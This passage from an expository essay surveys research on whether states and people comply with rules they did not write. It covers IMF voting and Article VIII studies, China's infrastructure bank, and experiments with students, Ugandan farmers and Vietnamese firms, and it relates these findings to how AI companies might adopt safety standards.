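American and British officials wrote most of the plan for the IMF, which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. Forty-four countries approved the plan at a conference in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944. Every member gets the same number of basic votes, but most votes depend on a member's *quota*, the sum it contributes, which roughly reflects the size of its economy.

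The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. A change to the quotas needs 85 percent, so the United States can block one alone. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have about 14 percent between them, so the other members could pass a change even if all five voted against it. An ordinary loan needs only a simple majority, so the United States would need allies to stop one.

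In the IMF's first years, the United States had about a third of the votes, and changing quotas required 80 percent. Its share has since halved, but the members raised the threshold to 85 percent, which preserved the American veto. This is close to what Ikenberry's theory predicts, since the United States has kept an advantage it secured in the 1940s even though it now has less economic weight.

### Whether signing changed what governments did

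The IMF's Article VIII forbids governments to restrict payments for ordinary international business. For example, if a company imports machinery, its government must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay the bill. A member can put off accepting this rule for as long as it likes, but cannot withdraw its acceptance. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting. This makes Article VIII a useful test of whether a promise affects behaviour, because many countries accepted a rule they had not written while others did not.

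*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons 2000) compared 133 members between 1967 and 1997. Compliance was far from perfect, and the Dominican Republic, which was committed to the rule for all 31 years, broke it in every one. But among countries in similar economic conditions that had recently restricted payments, those that had accepted the rule had a 69 percent chance of restricting them again, compared with 87 percent for those that had not. The gap reached 27 percentage points two years after a country lifted its restrictions and had almost vanished after six years.

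The IMF does not seem to have forced countries to comply, since those that borrowed from it were more likely to break the rule. Governments were more likely to comply if their neighbours did and if they had a strong reputation for the rule of law at home. Simmons concludes that they wanted to reassure investors, who could move their business to a neighbouring country. In Hurd's terms, they complied more out of self-interest than out of belief in the IMF's right to rule.

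The gap may partly reflect the selection problem. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) found that the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. IMF officials usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

Von Stein modelled the decisions to sign and to restrict payments together, to separate selection from the effect of signing. Countries that were more likely to sign than their economic circumstances would suggest also tended to restrict payments less than expected, so something unmeasured, such as a government's belief in open markets, had probably caused both. After allowing for this, von Stein found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing later. By this estimate,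 selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the usual methods had found.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a government may sign a treaty because it plans to comply, and then try harder to keep its word in a crisis because it has signed. It may also remove restrictions early to prepare for signing, in which case part of the improvement before signature is an effect of the treaty.

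They also questioned the statistics. When they ran von Stein's model assuming no selection, the estimated effect was less than four points larger in each of the first two years. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each accounted for the time since a country's last restriction.

Simmons and Hopkins then matched countries that signed with countries that did not but had similar economies and the same recent record of restrictions. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 points less likely to restrict payments, but the plausible range runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, which easily includes von Stein's 13. Matching also cannot account for unmeasured differences. Simmons and Hopkins used a government's other policies on trade and capital as rough substitutes for its political will.

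A change of government also helps separate the effect of a promise from the intention behind it, because the new leaders inherit a commitment they might never have made. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that Article VIII constrained governments less after power moved from the right to the left, but still had a significant effect. This remaining effect is harder to explain by selection alone. Signing probably made some difference, at least for a few years, though less than a simple comparison of signatories with other countries suggests.

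### Building a rival bank

China's economy grew much faster than its share of the IMF's votes. In December 2010 the members agreed to double quotas and shift more than six percentage points of quota share to underrepresented and fast-growing countries. China's voting share would rise from about 3.8 to 6.1 percent, and the United States would keep its veto. The change could not take effect without American consent, and Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

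During the delay, China founded its own bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Xi Jinping had proposed in October 2013. The United States discouraged its allies from joining, but Britain applied in March 2015, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea followed. The bank opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members.

China probably had other reasons besides the delay. It wanted influence in Asia and work for its construction companies, and it might have founded the bank even if Congress had acted promptly. China also stayed in the older organisations. The new bank pays for roads, power stations and other infrastructure, so it competes more with the World Bank than with the IMF, though it has also financed some projects jointly with the World Bank.

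China gave itself the same veto it had objected to elsewhere. It took about 26 percent of the votes in a bank whose most important decisions need 75 percent, so it can block them alone. The other members gained a second lender, but their say was no more equal than it was in Washington. Few of them could have built a third bank on terms they liked better, since China promised about $30 billion of the new bank's $100 billion in capital.

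### How much the victor gave up

Ikenberry takes the survival of the postwar organisations as a sign that weaker countries found the bargain worth keeping. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber offers a different explanation, that a group of powerful countries can go ahead without the others and so remove the status quo the others preferred. On Gruber's account, Mexico joined the North American Free Trade Agreement largely because the United States and Canada had already made a deal that threatened to leave it behind. Joining was better for Mexico than staying out, but it might have been better off still if neither agreement had existed.

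The same thing could happen to Pellam. Suppose it earns $100 million a year before its larger rivals create a safety certificate. Once hospitals prefer certified models, Pellam will earn $60 million a year without the certificate, or $80 million with it after paying for the tests. Pellam will join and may never leave, even though the standard has cost it $20 million a year. We couldn't tell from its membership whether it thought the standard was fair. Gruber's argument is weaker where the powerful need others to take part, as the Security Council did when it wanted African airports to turn away Libyan flights.

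In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), the political scientist Randall Schweller praises Ikenberry's book as a "hugely successful first step" but is sceptical of the other half of the bargain, that binding institutions effectively restrain the strongest country. In March 1999 the United States and its NATO allies began bombing Yugoslavia without the Council's authorisation. Four years later the United States failed to win the Council's support for invading Iraq and invaded anyway. Hurd argues that the United States bore a heavier burden because it acted without approval, so the Council did have some influence. But a limit of this kind only adds to the burden of acting, and a rich country can often bear it.

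In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry revisits his theory and considers the Iraq War and what he calls the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. If one American election could put that order in doubt, it had not bound the United States very tightly, though it had lasted more than seventy years by then.

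## Experiments on whether people follow rules they did not choose

After 1945 the United States helped write the rules for its former enemies, and it also gave them money and protection. The history alone can't show how much West Germany cooperated because it had a seat in the new organisations and how much because of the money and protection. The other cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. Apple, for example, chose the limit on certificate lifetimes and could also ruin an issuer that ignored it.

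An experiment can separate the two influences by keeping a rule and its penalties the same and changing only who chooses it.

### A fine chosen by vote or by computer

In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) divided 276 Brown University students into groups of four. In each round, a computer paired every student with another member of the group, and each student chose whether to cooperate or defect. Students earned a dollar for every fifty points.

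| Student's choice | Partner's choice | Student's points without the fine | Student's points with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defect | 40 | 40 |

Without the fine, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A student earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but if both defect, each gets 40 points instead of 50. The fine takes 12 points from anyone who defects against a cooperating partner. With the fine, a student can expect to earn slightly more by cooperating, but only if they are more than about 94 percent sure that the partner will cooperate too.

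The students played ten rounds without the fine, and by the end only 7 percent were cooperating. They then voted on whether to introduce it. The computer randomly selected whether a group's votes would count. If they didn't, it randomly selected whether the fine would apply. Students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for it.

In the next round, 72 percent of students cooperated in groups that had voted for the fine, compared with 50 percent in groups where the computer had imposed it. Part of this gap comes from the selection problem, because groups that voted for the fine contained more of its supporters, who might have cooperated more anyway. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore compared students who had voted the same way.

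| Student's own vote | Cooperated when the group chose the fine | Cooperated when the computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Among supporters, the vote made a difference of 24 percentage points, and the gap stayed between 20 and 32 points for the remaining nine rounds. At first, opponents cooperated no more after losing a vote than after the computer had overruled everyone. They cooperated more for a few rounds in the middle, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated, but this effect faded.

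Introducing the fine by vote raised cooperation by 55 points overall. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 36 of these points to the fine itself, more than twice the roughly 14 they attribute to the group having chosen it. They attribute about another 4 to the larger number of supporters.

Students also learn from a successful vote that others favour the fine, which might make them expect more cooperation. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues recruited another 148 students in 2009. They told some groups that at least two of the four members had voted for the fine, even though the computer had imposed it. In those groups, 62.5 percent of supporters cooperated, so the information could explain only about a fifth of the original gap.

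The students who voted against the fine most resemble a company like Pellam that loses an argument over a safety standard, and the vote did little to win them over. The computer is a poor match for Google or a victorious army, because it had nothing to gain from the fine. Students might have reacted much worse if a richer player had imposed the fine and kept the proceeds.

The stakes were also small, since a student who defected against a cooperating partner lost four cents once the fine applied. A company that must delay a release for a month has far more reason to put its own interests first, even if it had a vote.

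### When voting does not help

*The Democracy Effect* reanalyses the Brown data with a different statistical method and confirms the result. But it finds no effect in a second experiment, in which people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. This may be because a vote helps people coordinate. The Brown students had to guess what their partners would do, and choosing the fine together may have made cooperation the obvious guess, while people in the second experiment had no need to guess. If so, a vote might do more for an agreement to pause AI development, which each company will keep only if it expects its rivals to, than for a rule about how a company documents its tests.

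Voting can also produce a worse rule. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people into cooperative and uncooperative groups by how they had behaved in an earlier game. Each group then played under a system of monitoring, rewards and punishments. When the experimenters set the rules and made punishments high, even the uncooperative groups contributed a lot to the common good. When the groups could vote on the rules, the uncooperative ones failed to reach high contributions. An industry of reluctant companies might similarly choose a standard that is easy to accept but achieves little, as the chemical companies did when they let each member set its own pollution targets.

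### Elected monitors in Uganda

*Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (Grossman, 2011) describes an experiment with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 associations that sell their members' crops together. Grossman also published the experiment with Delia Baldassarri. The farmers face a problem similar to the students', because each may be tempted to sell privately to a middleman while the others hold out for a better price.

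The farmers played in groups of about ten. In each round, every farmer received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and secretly decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among the group's members. In a group of ten, a farmer who contributed a coin got back only a fifth of a coin, but the group as a whole gained.

Some groups played all six rounds without punishment. In the others, one farmer became a monitor after the second round and could spend a coin to take three coins from a farmer who had contributed too little. Half of these groups elected the monitor by secret ballot, and the rest drew lots. The monitor had the same powers either way and never faced re-election.

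Groups of farmers with a monitor chosen by lot contributed 15 percent more than groups with no monitor, and groups with an elected monitor contributed 25 percent more than groups with no monitor. Compared directly, groups with an elected monitor contributed 9 percent more than groups with one chosen by lot. This difference appeared in the third round, before any monitor had punished anyone, so farmers were not just reacting to stricter treatment. Fined farmers also raised their next contribution by almost a full coin under an elected monitor, compared with 0.57 coins under one chosen by lot.

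Elections might have worked by picking better monitors. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon had groups elect a leader to decide everyone's contributions. The groups did well mainly because they chose public-spirited leaders and replaced those who let them down. This explanation fits Uganda less well. Farmers tended to elect richer and better-educated men, but these traits did not predict how much a group contributed. The elected monitors had also contributed less in the first two rounds than the monitors chosen by lot. Grossman concedes that voters may have seen some quality the researchers missed, and there is weak evidence that elected monitors expected larger contributions.

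*Endogenous Institutions: a network experiment* (2023) found an effect of similar size. In loosely connected groups with a well-connected member as monitor, people contributed 8.6 percent more when they had elected the monitor. The increase was 22 percent in loosely connected groups that voted to have no monitor, which suggests that people may respond to having made the decision even when it gives nobody the power to punish them.

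The Ugandan farmers voted only on who would enforce the rule. A standards body that has already written its rules could still let smaller companies help choose the auditors, and the experiment gives some reason to expect that this would improve compliance.

### The dispute over fair procedure

Grossman also found that farmers cooperated more in their real associations when they considered the managers legitimate. This is only a correlation, and most of the evidence for a much broader claim is also correlational.

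The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people who regard the authorities as legitimate break fewer laws because they believe they ought to obey. Tyler and his colleagues think the police can earn this belief through fair procedure, which means treating people with respect, deciding neutrally and letting them explain themselves. An American presidential task force on policing adopted the argument in 2015.

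In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) repeat their 2017 objection that nobody has shown that fairer treatment makes people more obedient. A careful driver who respects the law might be stopped once in ten years and have a pleasant conversation with the officer, while a reckless driver is stopped every month and argues each time. A survey would find that the driver who thinks the police are fair also obeys the law, even if the officers' manners had no effect on either driver.

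Nagin and Telep's deeper objection is that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood and history, so a few polite encounters may change little. They particularly doubt that fair treatment by police reduces violence and theft, because people already accept the laws against those crimes. They still favour fair treatment for its own sake.

According to *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2017), Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from different fields justify going ahead with police reform. Posch has since used a randomised trial of Scottish policing and several online experiments to support the central role Tyler gives fair procedure.

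The Ugandan experiment supports Tyler's case by showing that a procedure can change behaviour. It does not resolve Nagin and Telep's deeper objection, because the farmers came from several villages and many probably had no settled opinion of the person they elected. Smaller AI companies have dealt with Google and OpenAI for years, and one open consultation may not change what they think of them. But a new rule about testing models, unlike a law against theft, has not been long accepted, so procedure could matter more.

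### What people think of international bodies

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most read a one-sentence description of an organisation, such as a statement that the IMF responds on time to financial crises, and then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading a description.

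The descriptions covered the United Nations' work on conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF. Each raised confidence by the following number of points, averaged across the three subjects.

| Quality | In how the body decides | In what it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Open decisions: 0.43 | Strengthens democracy within countries: 0.53 |
| Technocratic | Efficient decisions: 0.46 | Solves problems: 0.37 |
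| Fair | Equal say for members: 0.26 | Shares benefits equally: 0.38 |

On average, procedure raised confidence by 0.38 points and results raised it by 0.43, so neither was clearly more important. An equal say, the quality closest to authorship, had the smallest effect. None of the descriptions had a statistically significant effect on confidence in the UN's climate work, so these figures may not apply to every subject. Dellmuth and colleagues note that the largest effect was about as big as the difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. They also think that a single sentence probably has less effect than long experience of an organisation would.

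Other research gives more weight to who takes part. Dellmuth and colleagues cite Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer's finding that people view global environmental governance as more legitimate when civil society is involved. They also cite Tana Johnson's finding that organisations seem less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say.

Approval of this kind is still not compliance. Respondents give up nothing by rating their confidence, and the people Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed would not have to carry out the organisations' decisions.

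*How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk, 2024) came closer to measuring compliance by asking 978 officials from international organisations whether states would obey an imaginary organisation. On a scale from -2 to 2, expected compliance was 0.17 points higher if the organisation could impose economic sanctions than if it could only name and shame. It was 0.15 points higher if every member could take part in decisions than if a few powerful states dominated them. Stronger inspections and outside experts made no clear difference.

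These officials know how governments behave, but they were still predicting compliance, and only 8.4 percent of those invited took part in the survey. They may also have an interest in believing that fair procedures work, since many of them run such procedures.

### Companies that could comment on a rule

The most useful experiment for AI developers took place in Vietnamese factories and is reported in Malesky and Taussig's *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*. They worked with Vietnam's chamber of commerce, which has close ties to the government, on a draft rule to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. They randomly assigned companies to three groups. Chamber representatives explained the draft to the first group and asked for comments, explained it to the second without asking for comments, and gave the third only general information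 about the chamber's work.

About a year later, the chamber sent safety experts to every company. Companies that had been able to comment were 8 to 10 percent more likely to let the experts inspect their factories. On average, they complied with 42 percent of the relevant clauses, compared with 36 percent in the control group. J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials, reports that giving companies information without a chance to comment did not raise compliance.

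The figures of 42 and 36 percent count every company that refused an inspection as not complying at all. Companies that could comment refused less often, so the scores could differ even if the inspected factories were equally safe. For example, if the experts entered 53 of every 100 factories in the group that could comment and 45 in the other, and found 80 percent compliance in all of them, the scores would still be about 42 and 36 percent. Malesky and Taussig calculate that their finding holds if companies that refused an inspection were at most half as likely to comply as those that allowed one. That is plausible but untested, because nobody inspected the factories that refused.

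About 72 percent of the companies that could comment offered nothing specific enough to change the rule, and the effect on compliance was larger when Malesky and Taussig left out the companies that did offer something specific enough. So the invitation to comment seems to have mattered more than winning a concession. But it came on behalf of a government, and a company may be less impressed by an invitation from a competitor that stands to gain from the rule.

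*The Danger of Not Listening to Firms*, an earlier article by the same two researchers, suggests that asking for comments and then ignoring them would backfire on a rule-writer. Taking part made companies more likely to comply only if they thought the government was responsive to what they told it, and companies that thought it was not became even less likely to comply.
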